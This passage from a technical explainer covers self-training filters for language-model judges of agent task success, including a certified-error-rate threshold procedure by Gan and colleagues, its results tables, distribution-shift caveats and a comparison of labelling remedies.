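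This method relies on a classifier trained on a few hundred examples instead of the model's own confidence. The classifier starts from the same model, so it may share that model's weaknesses. Like STaR's filter, it may also accept faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Kato and colleagues ran only one round, so they did not test whether the classifier stays accurate after the model changes.

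### A filter with a certified error rate

Gan and colleagues went a step further by using labels to limit the filter's error rate. Their model judges whether an AI agent completed a task, such as booking something on a website, and gives each attempt a probability of success. In self-training, it labels the attempts with the lowest probabilities as failures and learns from them. One round works as follows:

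1. People label a set of attempts, and the researchers divide the tasks into two halves.
2. On the first half, they try 40 thresholds. Below each one, they count how many supposed failures were actually successes.
3. They repeat the count on many random resamples of the tasks. A threshold passes only if the error rate stays within a budget of 0.10 in about 99.9% of the resamples. This strict requirement makes up for trying 40 thresholds and is meant to give 95% confidence overall.
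4. They choose the passing threshold that covers the most attempts. If none passes, self-training stops.
5. The model labels every unlabelled attempt below the threshold as a failure, then retrains on those labels and its earlier data.
6. The researchers certify the new model on the other half of the labelled tasks, which never enter the training data.

As with a top-fraction filter, only the ranking of the scores matters, so recalibration cannot help a judge that fails.

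The researchers resample whole tasks because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In one set, a standard method that treated attempts as independent certified 98% of them at an error budget of 0.20. When the researchers resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded that budget 17.5% of the time, compared with the 5% the method was meant to guarantee.

Gan and colleagues later compared the labels from six harvests with the true outcomes. Coverage is the share of test attempts that the model can reject automatically within the 0.10 budget.

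| Harvest | Attempts labelled | Error rate | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live websites, pilot | 437 of 914 | 0.041 | 0.575 | 0.585 |
| Live websites, round 1 | 262 of 914 | 0.008 | 0.575 | 0.585 |
| Live websites, round 2 | 336 of 914 | 0.024 | 0.585 | 0.465 |
| Tool use, round 1 | 296 of 2,200 | 0.000 | 0.293 | 0.343 |
| Tool use, round 2 | 338 of 2,200 | 0.003 | 0.343 | 0.347 |
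| Simulated websites | 837 of 1,296 | 0.002 | 0.830 | 0.820 |

All six error rates were well within the budget. The method did not start when a model trained on other kinds of tasks could not judge tool use reliably enough.

But accurate labels did not guarantee a better model. The test set for live websites had only 200 attempts, so the gain from 0.575 to 0.585 is a difference of two attempts. The second round on live websites reduced coverage sharply, although fewer than 3% of its labels were wrong. Gan and colleagues attribute this to the harvest, which contained only failures, mostly obvious ones, so repeated training on it amplified that bias. The certificate limits how many labels are wrong, but it doesn't control which cases they cover or whether the remaining errors share a pattern.

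The guarantee also requires the unlabelled tasks to resemble the labelled ones. In these experiments they did, because the researchers split each collection of tasks at random. Suppose a developer instead certifies the filter on websites that show a confirmation page after each booking, then uses it on a site that returns to the home page. The model might give successful bookings there a low score and label them all as failures. The certificate would still show an error rate below 10%, because it covers only the kind of websites in the labelled set.

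Even on similar tasks, the certificate is approximate and improves as the number of labelled tasks grows. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, it failed at most 1% of the time. Methods with an exact guarantee for small samples certified nothing on any of the real collections.

### What the labels bought

The studies of active labelling and trained classifiers each include a run with few or no labels and a run with many, so the two remedies can be compared by how much of the difference in accuracy between those runs each one recovered. The label counts for the classifier include its validation sets.

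| Remedy | Labels used, compared with the run with many labels | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| CARE, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 20% | 71% |
| CARE, Qwen3-4B-Base | 20% | 55% |
| CARE, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20% | 88% |
| Classifier, maths problems | 20% | 88% |
| Classifier, questions about images | 38% | 85% |

The comparison is rough because CARE starts from majority voting without labels, while the maths classifier starts from fine-tuning on 200 labels. CARE's training sets are also much larger, so 20% means thousands of labels for CARE and 700 for the classifier.

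The certified filter doesn't fit in the table because Gan and colleagues measured coverage instead of accuracy. They compared two uses of the same 175 labelled attempts on live websites. Using them to certify the filter gave a coverage of 0.585 after one round, while using them as ordinary training data gave 0.540, a difference of nine attempts on a test set of 200.
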